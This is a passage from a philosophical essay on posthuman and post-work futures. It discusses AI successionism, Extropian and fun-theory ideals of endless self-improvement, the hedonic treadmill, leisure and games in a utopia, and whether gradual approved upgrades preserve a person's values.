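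*How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, goes further and makes a future's moral worth depend on whether we can recognise it as human. Hoel asks what murder could mean to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself. The difficulty of answering is a good reason to distrust our judgements about such minds. But he presents his principle as an axiom, and it seems to confuse what we can judge with what is valuable. Our failure to understand a strange being's life doesn't make its suffering matter less.

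In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit mostly asks why the view spreads, not whether it is true. Many people who build AI have heard that it might destroy humanity, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that replacing humanity would be noble or inevitable relieves this tension. A commenter objected that almost any belief could be explained away like this, including the belief that AI is dangerous, which may appeal to people who enjoy knowing a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that arguments about value and the distant future are so hard that people without philosophical training tend to reach conclusions that suit them. He may be right, but then we should be suspicious of convenient conclusions on every side, and we still wouldn't know which of them are false.

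His direct arguments are better. He says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then write as if they had defended the kinds that are likely to happen if nobody intervenes. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would probably take force or trickery. We also understand consciousness and value poorly, and might permanently destroy things whose worth we hadn't grasped.

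Kulveit thinks individuals and societies could become much wiser than they are now, and he leaves open that a later humanity might decide, after reflection, to hand control to something else. This is a strong case for delay, since extinction can't be undone and a handover can usually wait. Sutton would probably answer that nobody can delay on humanity's behalf. But if nobody can make that choice for everyone, it is hard to see how succession could be voluntary either.

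## The view that endless self-improvement is a good life

Faggella wants humanity's successor to go on developing new powers. Many transhumanists want to do this themselves, and some think a person could enjoy a very long life only by continually growing. As Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet had already asked whether humans might improve without limit, and suggested that medicine could lengthen life without any fixed limit. But Condorcet expected that even a healthy man would eventually find life a burden. Later writers have asked how a person might put off that point indefinitely.

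### The Extropian principles

Max More, who was president of the Extropy Institute, gave the ideal of endless self-improvement its best-known statement in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998). He defines extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". Perpetual progress, the first of his seven principles, means seeking more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, an indefinite lifespan, and "advancing without end". The second, self-transformation, means continual moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement through critical thinking, experiment and technologies that alter the brain. More says that Extropians choose "challenge over comfort". He thinks they can't be satisfied with themselves as they are, because a probing mind can always imagine a better self.

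But a pianist can imagine playing better and still be content with how she played tonight. More partly allows for this, since he wants people to affirm their present worth while they improve. His principle of self-direction also lets people decide for themselves how to change "or to stay the same". In 1998 he wrote that where others say enough is enough, Extropians say "Forward! Upward! Outward!" The corresponding passage in *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) only suggests trying again with a fresh approach, and he now wants growth in "healthy directions".

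The principles state an ideal but offer little argument for it. In a mailing-list exchange, a critic told More that the first principle added little to the others and oversimplified progress. More was sympathetic but didn't want to drop it.

### Vinge's dilemma

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that an immortal mind would have to grow. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is mainly about the arrival of intelligence greater than human, but it also considers the best outcome he could imagine, in which people themselves become superhuman. Vinge wrote that a mind of fixed capacity couldn't live for ever, because within a few thousand years it would be repeating itself like a loop of tape. But he also asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have, when it looked back, with the soul it was originally.

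In the interview *Singular Visionary*, the journalist Kevin Kelly (1995) asked Vinge about his dream in life, and Vinge said he would like to be much smarter and live for ever. He added that if he became a billion times bigger, the new creature would resemble him about as much as he resembled the fertilised egg he came from, and that this was "beginning to sound like death again". Kelly replied that it sounded like birth. Vinge compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye. There is still plenty of blue when the dye is poured into a bath, and some in a swimming pool, but eventually it is like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic.

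The choice resembles Williams's choice between boredom and a changed character, except that Vinge attributes the boredom to limited capacity. His image of the dye suggests that growth needn't destroy anything, since all the dye is still in the ocean. In Parfit's terms, a woman who kept every memory and desire, and added a billion new ones, would be very strongly connected to her earlier self. Only the share of her mind that came from that self would have shrunk. This hardly matters for her memories, since she could still recall her mother's kitchen whenever she liked, but it matters more for her desires, which compete for her time. If she once longed to restore a garden and now wants a billion other things just as much, she may never get round to it.

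Vinge also overlooks forgetting. A person of fixed capacity would presumably forget most of a ten-thousand-year life, and she could enjoy a novel for the fortieth time if she had forgotten it, even if her life looked like a tape loop to an observer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* (2009) said that he might be satisfied with ups and downs that never got any larger, because his memory was so bad. But forgetting would also weaken her links with her past, so it doesn't fully resolve the dilemma.

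Yudkowsky suggests another reply in the same essay. He can't imagine being a mind the size of a galaxy, but he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. He asks whether fulfilling all the goals he can now foresee shouldn't be enough for him. His later selves could then pursue the goals they foresee. On this view, he has reason to begin even if he feels no kinship with the last of them.

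### Why a fixed paradise would pall

Yudkowsky has worked out in more detail what endless growth would have to be like for people to enjoy it, a subject he calls fun theory. He first sketched it in *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which he later marked as obsolete, and then wrote a series of essays in December 2008 and January 2009. In *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, he advises anyone designing a utopia to picture a typical day in the life of someone who has had time to get used to it. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he would never have to work again and that the streets were paved with gold, but two months later he might not be having much fun.

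A person could try to escape this by altering what she enjoys. *Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has carved 162,329 table legs and wants nothing more than to reach 200,000. Peer has already spent 67 years studying the brain and written more than three hundred comic operas. Software he uses to manage his own mind now makes carving seem fascinating. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the others, and might as well have altered himself to love noughts and crosses.

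A commenter pointed out that Peer's software picks his occupations at random, so his making table legs doesn't prove that he had run out of better things to do. Yudkowsky's complaint doesn't depend on Peer having run out, but it does assume that something can be wrong with a life even if the person living it finds it completely absorbing. Williams made a similar assumption when he rejected the idea of treating boredom with a drug.

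According to Yudkowsky, people enjoy problems that are hard enough to occupy them but not so hard that they can learn nothing by trying. Solving such a problem uses up some of the fun, since nobody can have the same insight twice. He argues that clever people wouldn't necessarily run out of fun sooner, even though they learn faster, because greater ability also brings new problems within reach. Humans would be bored by tasks that can occupy a chimpanzee for a lifetime, but they can also enjoy puzzles that are beyond it, such as a Rubik's Cube.

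### A player with endless time

Suppose a woman who has never seen a Rubik's Cube spends months solving one. She discovers operators, which are sequences of turns that move a few pieces and leave the rest in place. She also learns about parity, which explains why no sequence of turns can swap just two pieces. Then she has to decide what to do next.

If she keeps solving cubes, the second may still be difficult enough to enjoy, but by the hundredth she will be following a routine. She may find this relaxing, but she will no longer be discovering anything.

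If she moves sideways, she gains more from puzzles that are less like the first. A larger cube would let her reuse most of what she knows, while chess or codebreaking would require new ideas. She probably wouldn't run out of such puzzles. Yudkowsky argues that there would be more than enough even if the number a mind could enjoy grew only as the square of its size. If size means the number of brain cells, about 86 billion, she would have about 7 × 10^21 problems, enough to last more than 200 trillion years at one a second. The choice of unit is arbitrary, but the estimate suggests that she would run out of memory, or start to find that different puzzles taught the same lessons, long before she ran out of puzzles.

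If she gains new capacity, some problems that were impossible for her become merely very hard. Someone who has solved the Cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes the Cube, and with a larger mind she might understand subjects that no present human could. But the old puzzles become trivial. Yudkowsky thinks part of the sadness of such a life would be having to leave each level after exploring only a tiny fraction of it. He compares this to his habit of trying to kill every monster in computer games.

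He can't prove that harder problems would always interest her, but he offers some evidence. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet he thinks people can have far more than four times as much fun. This is a single comparison, and only humans have judged it. He also appeals to the busy beaver numbers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed set of internal states, and each busy beaver number is the longest time that a machine with a given number of states can run before stopping. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and mathematicians didn't prove the fifth, 47,176,870, until 2024. No single program can calculate them all, so finding the numbers for larger machines may keep requiring new insights.

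Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive. One commenter couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than making another table leg. The supply of new problems doesn't answer this objection, because the problems also have to be worth solving. In the 2002 sketch, Yudkowsky says people would need to be emotionally involved in such problems and find satisfaction at every stage, not just a burst of pleasure at the end.

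### Why the effort must be one's own

Fun theory also requires people to improve through their own efforts. Yudkowsky says that in a race it matters that the other runners are real, that you might lose, and that you rely on your own skill and willpower. Someone who pressed a button to win would miss most of what made the race worth running. If a machine could copy the solution to the Cube into the player's brain, she would be able to solve it but would miss the months of working it out.

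A commenter on *Complex Novelty* thought that being able to copy knowledge directly would spoil much of the fun, because learning that way would take no effort and learning the slow way would mean pretending that the quick way didn't exist. But marathon runners enjoy running even though they could drive, so people can value a difficult way of doing something when an easier one is available. The comment is more troubling for people who want to be useful. A doctor who has spent twenty years looking for a cure can't keep looking in the same spirit once anyone can buy it cheaply. Yudkowsky agrees that she should accept the cure, since the patients matter more than her fun, but she would then need another purpose.

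### How fast a mind could grow

In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky asks how long the growth could last. People tend to notice changes in proportion to what they already have. For example, a second candle clearly brightens a room lit by one candle, but is barely noticeable in a bright room. If enjoyment works like this, people may want each year to be better than the last by the same percentage, which means exponential growth.

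He first supposes, as a joke, that pleasure is proportional to the mass of some chemical in the brain. If one's best experience improved by 10 per cent a year, the chemical would form a black hole in under 1,200 years. A digital mind might avoid this by recording its pleasures as numbers, but nobody knows whether writing down a bigger number would make it feel more pleasure.

His more serious calculation assumes a 2 per cent improvement every year and that fun grows as the cube of a mind's size:

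1. At 2 per cent a year, fun increases tenfold about every 116 years.
2. A mind ten times as large has a thousand times as much fun, so it needs ten times as much matter about every 350 years.
3. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, which allows 80 tenfold increases. Eighty times 350 years is 28,000 years.

This estimate starts from a single atom, but a human brain already contains about 10^26, which leaves 54 tenfold increases and only about 19,000 years. Even that assumes one mind could collect every atom in the observable universe, and most of them are billions of light years away, too far to reach in that time. Sharing the atoms among more people wouldn't change the figure much, since each tenfold increase in the number of people would shorten everyone's time by only about 350 years.

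Yudkowsky thinks people might last until the end of the universe if they could be satisfied with growing by a fixed amount each year. A mind of 100 units that added 2 a year would improve by 2 per cent in its first year, but by only 0.02 per cent a year once it had reached 10,000 units. If people notice only proportional changes, such a mind would have to look back over longer and longer periods to see any progress, though it could still enjoy new problems in the meantime. The slowdown is therefore a problem only for people who insist on growing by a constant percentage, which would give them a much shorter life.

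### Whether progress has final value

Fun theory explains how growth might continue without becoming dull, but it doesn't establish that growth is good in itself. More seems to think progress is valuable for its own sake. He describes law and government as means to "happiness and progress", and treats technology as a means to improving life. His definition of extropy also includes the capacity for improvement, along with vitality and intelligence. If it included only the capacity for improvement, people would be improving themselves to get better at improving themselves. Vitality and intelligence give the ideal more content, but much of the value of intelligence comes from what it lets people understand or make.

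Suppose two women each live for a thousand years, and their lives contain the same total amount of friendship, discovery and pleasure. One woman's life gets steadily better, while the other's stays equally good from start to finish. Many people would prefer the improving life, which suggests that they value progress partly for its own sake. But few would think the other woman had wasted her thousand years. A third woman, who had every ability from birth and never needed to learn anything, seems to have missed something. This supports the view that learning has some value for its own sake, alongside other goods, but it doesn't show that learning must continue forever or that nothing else can make a year worthwhile.

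Yudkowsky may put too much weight on learning. He says he could imagine carving one table leg if it taught him something, and a commenter asked whether he wouldn't make four so that he could have a table. In *In Praise of Boredom* he exempts some repetition, such as breathing, because nobody could avoid it. People could avoid cooking a familiar supper for friends, but many don't want to. The supper teaches the cook nothing, and it would be odd to call the evening a failure for that reason.

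People who think all value lies in how experiences feel make a more basic objection. The blog Qualia Computing accuses fun theory of the "severe delusion" that value comes from the object of an experience. If the blog is right, nothing is wrong with Peer's life if carving feels as good as mathematics did. An objective list theorist can say that understanding the brain was a better use of his time. For a hedonist, growth is only a means to feeling better, so it is reasonable to ask whether growth does make people feel better.

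### The treadmill objection

The hedonic treadmill is the hypothesis that people soon adapt to a gain and return to about their earlier level of satisfaction. *The Hedonic Treadmill Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the concept to the psychologists Brickman and Campbell, who wrote about it in 1971. Yudkowsky explains it by evolution. Creatures that stayed satisfied with what they had would usually have left fewer descendants, so perhaps we evolved to keep pursuing happiness that fades whenever we reach it.

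He cites early studies in which lottery winners were not significantly happier than average after a few years or even months. People with severed spinal cords adapted more than they had expected, but after six months were still about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison groups. He also cites twin studies in which genes, or something else that identical twins share, accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variation in happiness, though a commenter found a figure of 50 per cent. Both figures describe differences between people in existing circumstances, so they don't show how far a new technology could raise everyone's happiness. The lottery studies are also weak evidence about self-improvement, because the winners gained money without necessarily learning to do anything new.

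Even if the hypothesis is true, its importance depends on what happens when someone stops improving. If she returns to the same level of happiness whether or not she improves, she loses no happiness by stopping. If she can keep her level only by continuing to gain, stopping will make her miserable, and she is trapped much like someone on a treadmill. In both cases, her life could still be very good if the level is high. The objection is only that the next gain won't make her life any happier.

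Defenders can reply that happiness isn't the only thing that matters. A woman who learns Greek and can now read Homer may rate her happiness at seven out of ten both before and after, and still have gained something. This reply is reasonable, but it won't persuade a hedonist. Yudkowsky considers improving life so quickly that people reach a higher level before they tire of the last one, but that requires exponential growth that would use up the universe.

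They could also change how the mind adapts. Yudkowsky hesitates to remove adaptation, partly because good events may feel good partly by comparison with less good ones, and partly because removing it seems close to removing boredom. A commenter answered that boredom is getting tired of reading the same book every day, while adaptation is getting a new book every day and no longer being pleased. A person might lose adaptation without losing boredom. But Yudkowsky says people should delete "without a qualm" a genetic set point that no improvement in circumstances could shift. In the *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom likewise treats raising well-being as a separate task from lengthening life and improving the mind. He warns people to prune their emotions carefully, since all of them have natural functions. Another commenter wanted to keep his low baseline of happiness because he thought it made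 him creative.

If such a change were possible, it would answer the treadmill objection, but it would also weaken the case for endless growth. Someone who could become lastingly happier without becoming more capable would no longer need to grow to be happier. She might still want to, out of curiosity or to make something difficult, and those are better reasons than the fear of feeling worse if she stopped.

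### Growth at a chosen pace

These arguments don't require growth to be continuous. Yudkowsky does suggest a minimum rate, since a mind would have to become intelligent enough to fit its new memories and skills together. But that rate depends on how quickly memories accumulate, and it allows long rests. If a woman has far more to enjoy at her present level than she could ever get through, she misses very little by staying there for two hundred years. She would lose more by moving on too quickly, because she would leave more of it unenjoyed.

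Forced improvement also tends to remove what makes improvement enjoyable, according to fun theory. If the puzzle player had to install a new ability every month to keep her job, she would skip the discovery, and she might never have a free evening to use the last ability before it became obsolete. More's principles would protect her from a government that ordered her to upgrade. They offer less protection from rivals, because he favours voluntary exchange and nobody would have ordered her to upgrade, even though refusing would mean giving up her living.

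## The view that a good life needs rest and play

Being capable normally means being able to do something, and a person who spent their life only on becoming more capable would never do it. Several philosophers have similarly argued that work and improvement need some purpose beyond themselves, but they disagree about whether that purpose is thought, rest, company or play.

### Aristotle's regress argument

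Near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people do many things for the sake of something else. Bridle-makers serve riders, and riders in an army serve the general, who aims at victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he says, the chain would never end and our desire would be "empty and vain". We would never reach anything we wanted for its own sake.

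The argument shows that if anything is worth wanting, some things must be worth having for their own sake. It doesn't show that everyone has a single ultimate end, and Aristotle allows that there may be several. He also thinks people want some things, such as honour and pleasure, both for themselves and for the happiness they bring. An immortal could therefore keep improving for ever without falling into the regress, provided she found some of the steps good in themselves. The argument counts only against improvement whose whole purpose is further improvement. It mostly doesn't apply to More, because he also values vitality and intelligence. It applies more to people who upgrade only to keep up with rivals, and want to keep up only so that they can go on upgrading.

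In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we are busy in order to have leisure, as we make war in order to live in peace. He distinguishes leisure from amusement, which he counts as relaxation that people need because they can't work continuously. He thinks it would be childish to work hard all one's life in order to amuse oneself. He thinks contemplation, which means dwelling on truths one already understands, is the best use of leisure because nothing comes of it apart from the contemplating. To support this, he argues that contemplation is the only activity that suits the gods. He says they would look absurd making contracts and repaying deposits, they have no dangers to face bravely, and a living being that neither acts nor makes anything can only contemplate.

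That conclusion is a little hasty, since the gods might also sing or tell jokes. Aristotle also expects people who already have knowledge to spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still seeking it, whereas fun theory says most of the enjoyment comes from finding out. Many scientists would surely be sorry to be handed a finished theory of everything. Even so, asking what would be worth doing for beings who lacked nothing is a good way to find out what is valuable for its own sake, and later writers have reached quite different answers by asking it.

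### Leisure and the break from work

The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper took up the ancient idea of leisure in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948). Whitmer explains in *Cult* that people now tend to think of leisure as time to refresh themselves before going back to work. For Pieper, true leisure is the high point of human life, and it can take a good deal of effort.

The distinction depends on what the free time is for. If a manager sends her staff out for a walk at noon because they make fewer mistakes afterwards, the walk is part of the working day. If one of them walks by the river because he loves the river, he is at leisure, even if he too makes fewer mistakes afterwards. Pieper regards leisure as an attitude of mind, so a holiday spent planning next year's sales would not count.

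In passages that Commonweal quotes, Pieper describes this attitude as a stillness in which a person lets go and opens himself to the world. Someone capable of it "does not disappear into function". Pieper opposed a way of life he called total work, in which even rest exists for the sake of output. A future of constant competition could contain plenty of that kind of rest. If sleep, jokes and music made workers more productive, employers might insist on them. A visitor who saw the workers singing in the evening would need to know why they sang to tell whether they had the attitude Pieper describes.

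Pieper's account of leisure is partly religious: he traces leisure to worship and hopes that people will pass from daily toil to an endless celebration. A reader who doesn't share his faith may doubt that people learn anything about the world by being still, or that being still is better than digging a garden. But the difference between rest that people value for itself and rest that serves production doesn't depend on his theology.

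### Projects that use themselves up

A life can contain ends that are good in themselves and still come to seem empty. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, imagines a scientist who values discovery for its own sake. She solves one problem after another. Each step makes sense to her, but the whole begins to feel like endless striving. Setiya traces her trouble to the way her work is structured in time, not to Aristotle's regress, since she doesn't pursue her discoveries for the sake of anything else.

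He calls an activity telic, from the Greek word for a goal, if it aims at an end point where it will be finished. Walking home, writing an essay and earning a promotion are telic. An atelic activity has no such end point. Someone walking with no destination can stop, but she can't complete the walk, and she already has what she wants from it while she is walking. MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* quotes him giving reading, parenting and time with friends as other examples.

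Setiya argues that a life made up only of telic activities works against itself:

1. The goals that a person has yet to reach give purpose to her life.
2. She engages with each goal by trying to reach it.
3. If she fails, she doesn't get what she wanted. If she succeeds, the goal can no longer guide what she does.
4. She therefore spends her days removing, one by one, the things that give her days a purpose.

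Setiya compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". His scientist can keep finding new goals, but she will relate to each in the same way, so he thinks living for ever wouldn't help her. The endless supply of puzzles that Yudkowsky promises wouldn't help either if all she cared about was having solved them. Unlike Elina Makropulos, who ran out of things to want, the scientist always has a next problem, but she wonders what it will all come to.

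Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities, including those that projects already involve. The scientist who did science in order to have solved problems can instead solve them for the sake of doing science. Friends can build a model in order to spend the afternoon together. Setiya doesn't tell anyone to give up projects, and he accepts that completing them can be worthwhile for its own sake.

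Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, replies that a completed project can remain part of a person's life. Someone who earns a degree in philosophy can then see questions she would never have thought to ask, and her later work builds on the earlier. This is a good answer for projects with lasting results. A surgeon who perfects an operation can go on saving patients with it for thirty years. The answer is weaker for someone who acquires each ability only to acquire the next, because her achievements lead only to more of the same.

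Kauppinen also doubts that atelic activities could make a life meaningful by themselves. He imagines someone who gives up his career to wander about, smoke weed and see his friends. It would make no difference if this man weren't around to go paddleboarding tomorrow. Kauppinen defines a meaningful life as one that merits attitudes such as pride and a sense of purpose, and he may be right that this man's life doesn't. But a life can go very well for the person living it without earning anyone's admiration.

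He also argues that the worth of an atelic activity depends on the project it belongs to. An accountant who does difficult mathematics to defraud pensioners can't redeem her life by concentrating on the mathematics. But the fraud may explain our reaction to this case. Nobody needs the solution to a crossword, and people don't usually think this spoils the pleasure of solving one.

The two philosophers agree more about parenting and friendship. Kauppinen describes these as commitments to something that exists only while people keep it up. A mother can work hard at being a good parent for decades without ever finishing. Such a commitment seems a better model for a very long life than the aimless walk, because it leaves room for effort and growth without making everything depend on the next result.

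### What would be left to do

The philosopher Bernard Suits asked what people would do if every need were met. *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue whose hero is the insect from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in the winter. Suits's answer is that people would play games, and he supports it with a definition of a game. Danaher (2017), in *Building a Postwork Utopia*, uses golf to explain its three main parts:

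- **A goal that makes sense apart from the game.** In golf, this is getting a small ball into a hole.
- **Rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching it.** A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- **A willingness to accept those rules** because they make the game possible.

Playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The woman with the Rubik's Cube is playing a game, since she could have pulled the Cube apart and put it back together in the right order.

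The definition covers much more than sport. Suppose people could have a house by wishing for it. A man who still built his own with a hammer and saw would be choosing a slower method for the sake of building, so by Suits's definition he would be playing a game. So would a scientist who refused to look up an answer a machine had already found. Much of what we now call work could therefore survive in utopia, though it would no longer be necessary.

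This makes it plausible that people's remaining struggles would be games, but it doesn't show that games would be all they had left. Someone listening to a quartet, or sitting in the sun with an old friend, needn't be trying to overcome an obstacle. Suits also had doubts about the ideal. Late in the dialogue, the Grasshopper foresees people learning that they have only been playing games and deciding that such lives are hardly worth living. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, calls the book's conclusion about play and the good life "quixotic", and Danaher finds Suits equivocal.

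Danaher reports a clearer account of why games might be valuable, by the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka, who gives two reasons. The first is that games let people achieve things. Overcoming more complicated obstacles is a greater achievement, and game designers can make obstacles as complicated as they like. The second is that the value of a game lies in the process. A chess match is telic because it has an end point, but checkmate matters only because it gives the players something to try for. They aim at winning in order to play, and Setiya advises the scientist to think of her problems in the same way.

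### Deep Utopia

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a future in which AI development has gone extremely well. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes two of the stages he discusses. In a post-scarcity world, technology can do all economically valuable work at almost no cost. In a post-instrumental world, it can also outperform people at tasks they might expect to keep, such as raising children. Bostrom distinguishes two corresponding levels of redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that nobody needs human labour, while deep redundancy means that much of what people do in their free time also loses its practical purpose. For example, a pill could replace exercise, and a direct change to the brain could replace study.

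Rest and play would easily survive shallow redundancy. People without jobs could garden, raise children and play football, and The Economist points out that aristocrats, monks, athletes and the retired already live in some of these ways. Deep redundancy is a harder test, because a man who gardens for the vegetables, reads to inform himself and runs to stay healthy would lose his reason for all three. Anything he still wanted to do would be something he had already valued for its own sake. Aristotle applies much the same test when he says that we would choose honour and pleasure even if nothing resulted from them.

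Bostrom thinks that several kinds of value could survive even this:

- **Pleasure**, which doesn't depend on being useful.
- **The texture of experience**, such as the appreciation of beauty or of an important truth.
- **Activity done for its own sake**, as when people dance because they like dancing.
- **Artificial purpose**, which people create by setting themselves goals, including those of games.
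- **Social and cultural ties**, which can give someone a reason to do a thing herself, such as keeping a promise or continuing a family tradition.

Social ties may be the most important of these for people who want to be useful. A girl may want her father to read her a bedtime story even if a machine could read it better, so he can be useful to her without being the best at anything.

Some evidence suggests that people will continue an activity after machines surpass them at it. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But most people who played chess before 1997 played it for its own sake, and nobody depended on them to find the best move. Their enthusiasm is much weaker evidence of how a doctor or an engineer would feel.

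### Whether leisure without need is empty

John Maynard Keynes forecast a great increase in leisure but expected people to dread it, because they had been trained "to strive and not to enjoy". A generation that grew up without work might not have this habit of striving. A more troubling objection to a life of leisure is that nobody would have anything left to contribute.

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill felt something like this at the age of twenty. His upbringing had made him want to reform the world. As Setiya recounts, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for happened at once, and realised that he wouldn't. Until then he had had little idea of what was worth doing except relieving suffering. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, because in it he found pleasures that had nothing to do with struggle and would grow richer as people's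 lives improved.

Mill's case therefore partly supports both sides. A life spent on meeting needs had left him unable to imagine being happy without them, but he learned to enjoy things that no reform could make redundant. This is only one case, and his harsh education might explain the breakdown just as well. Still, it suggests that people who have only ever worked may have to learn how to use leisure, so how it feels at first is a poor guide to its value.

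Danaher calls the problem of contribution a possible "meaning deficit". He draws on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who thinks people's lives gain meaning when they direct their minds towards the good, the true and the beautiful. On this view, what people do must make a difference to what happens, and Danaher worries that automation will stop it from doing so. Scientists already depend on algorithms they don't fully understand, and people in a fully automated world might be healthy and rich but only receive the benefits of what machines do. Some writers add that work provides excellence, community, social contribution and status. Danaher replies that many jobs are miserable and that people can find these goods elsewhere, but he admits he has doubts about a long life without work.

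Danaher argues that people could flourish by playing ever more elaborate games. Hurka thinks a life of games would be inferior because it would cut the players off from the good and the true. Danaher responds that moral projects make sense only while people suffer or lack things, and that inquiry makes sense only while they are ignorant. He thinks a world without suffering or ignorance would surely be a utopia, so its lack of such projects shouldn't count as a fault.

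Danaher is right that nobody should preserve a disease to give doctors a purpose, though a doctor whose patients no longer needed her would still have lost something. He also treats the good and the true too much as ways of fixing the world's problems. People can be kind to friends who lack nothing, and the theory of evolution is still worth understanding even though Darwin already discovered it. A utopia with friendship and understanding would be better than one with only games, and it would need no more hardship.

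Bostrom replies by appealing to a wider range of goods. The Economist reports that he thinks most people would still enjoy things like good food, and that those who found life too easy could set themselves challenges, such as settling a new planet and trying to build a civilisation from scratch. The venture would be optional, and the settlers would know they could call for help at any time, but within the expedition they could still really depend on one another. If a settler promised to bring water to the camp and didn't, her companions would go thirsty that evening.

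The Economist asks whether even adventures like this would eventually stop feeling worthwhile, and how long people could be happy moving from one passion to the next. Nobody knows, and the evidence is no better than it was for Williams's prediction that immortals would get bored. People in Bostrom's most advanced utopia could also alter their minds to prevent boredom, but Williams would object to that as he did to a drug against boredom.

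All these replies assume that people are free to stop working once machines can meet their needs. Bostrom notes that some kinds of competition are coordination failures, in which everyone would have more time for better things if they all agreed to stop competing. Without such an agreement, people could have all the technology of his utopia but no time to enjoy it.

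## Does gradual change approved at every step preserve what matters?

Few people would agree to become unrecognisable overnight, but many might agree to a small upgrade that left them much as they were, and later to another. Bostrom lists gradual change and free choice at each step among the conditions that would help a person survive becoming posthuman. Yudkowsky is content to leave distant changes to the later selves who will face them. Suppose a woman accepts fifty upgrades over a very long life and is glad of each one, but would have been appalled to see the final result at the start. Defenders of gradual change have to explain why her approval of each step should count for more than the objection she would have had at the start.

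### Gandhi and the pills

Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, describes a case in which approving each change doesn't seem to preserve what matters. Someone offers Gandhi, the Indian leader famous for non-violence, a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. He then gets an offer of the same sum for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. With 99 per cent of his reluctance left, he would be unlikely to kill anybody, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. He accepts, and then gets the same offer again.

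Gandhi might decide to stop at five pills, because 95 per cent of his pacifism is the least he can rely on. But the man who decides about the sixth pill will care slightly less about pacifism, and 90 per cent will seem good enough to him. At 90 per cent, he will be comfortable with 85. If each Gandhi accepts a successor who is 5 points more murderous than himself, he will eventually be killing people indiscriminately. If each pill removes a hundredth of his original reluctance to kill, he will have none left after a hundred pills.

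Approving every step doesn't amount to approving the whole change, because each Gandhi compares the next one only with himself. Approval differs in this way from height, where a man taller than a second man must also be taller than anyone the second man is taller than. After the first pill, nobody uses the original Gandhi's standards to compare the result with him, so Gandhi makes a hundred separate decisions and never considers whether a pacifist should become a murderer.

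A far-sighted Gandhi would realise that taking the first pill makes the second more attractive, and he would refuse the first unless he could be sure of stopping. So approval means much more when a person knows where a step is likely to lead. The woman with fifty upgrades probably didn't know, since nobody could have told her before the first upgrade what the thirtieth would make her want.

Alexander compares Gandhi to someone playing a computer game who plans to go to bed at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth a little lost sleep, and they seem worth it again every ten minutes until sunrise. The player will be sorry in the morning because he still wants what he wanted the evening before. Once the pills have made Gandhi a murderer, he has no regrets because they have changed what he wants, so his contentment isn't evidence of whether the change was good.

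The first self's horror doesn't prove that the change is bad either. A slaveholder might take a series of pills, each of which makes him slightly more sympathetic to the people he owns. At the start, he would refuse a single pill that turned him into an abolitionist, and the man he eventually becomes would disgust him. But his initial view would be wrong, and few of us would want to protect him from the change. Gandhi's case persuades us partly because we already agree with Gandhi. It shows that approval at every step doesn't guarantee a good result, but we still need another way to tell good results from bad ones.

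### How quickly connections could disappear

A simple calculation illustrates how much a person could lose in small steps. The figures are invented, because nobody has measured anything of the kind. Suppose each upgrade keeps 95 per cent of whatever psychological connections to the first self remain. After *n* upgrades, the share left is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

| Upgrades | Original connections left |
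|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 45 | 9.9% |
| 90 | 1% |

If each upgrade removes 5% of the original psychological traits a person still has, fewer than half are left after 14 upgrades and fewer than a tenth after 45. Yet psychological continuity is never broken, because each self is strongly connected to the one before.

Smaller steps only delay the loss. If each upgrade kept 98 per cent of connections, fewer than half would be left after 35 upgrades and fewer than a tenth after 114. The loss is less alarming if it is slow, because people lose many connections in an ordinary lifetime anyway. The woman in the table, who loses half her connections in 14 upgrades, would lose them in just over a year at one upgrade a month, but in 140 years at one every ten years.

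The calculation also assumes that every connection is equally likely to be lost. If the upgrades never touched 30 per cent of them, and each upgrade removed a twentieth of the others that remained, she would still have 64 per cent after 14 upgrades and 37 per cent after 45, and would never have less than 30 per cent. Over a long enough life, how much she keeps depends more on what the upgrades leave alone than on how gradual they are.

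On Williams's account, if the upgrades would replace the woman's present aims, she has no reason now to want the last self's life. The approvals don't change this, since they come from later selves with other aims. She may still have good reason to accept the first few upgrades.

Parfit would say that someone who changes gradually can reasonably care less about a future self who keeps only a tenth of her psychological connections. Her approval of each step wouldn't matter to him in itself, because Relation R, the psychological connectedness and continuity he thinks matters in survival, doesn't depend on consent.

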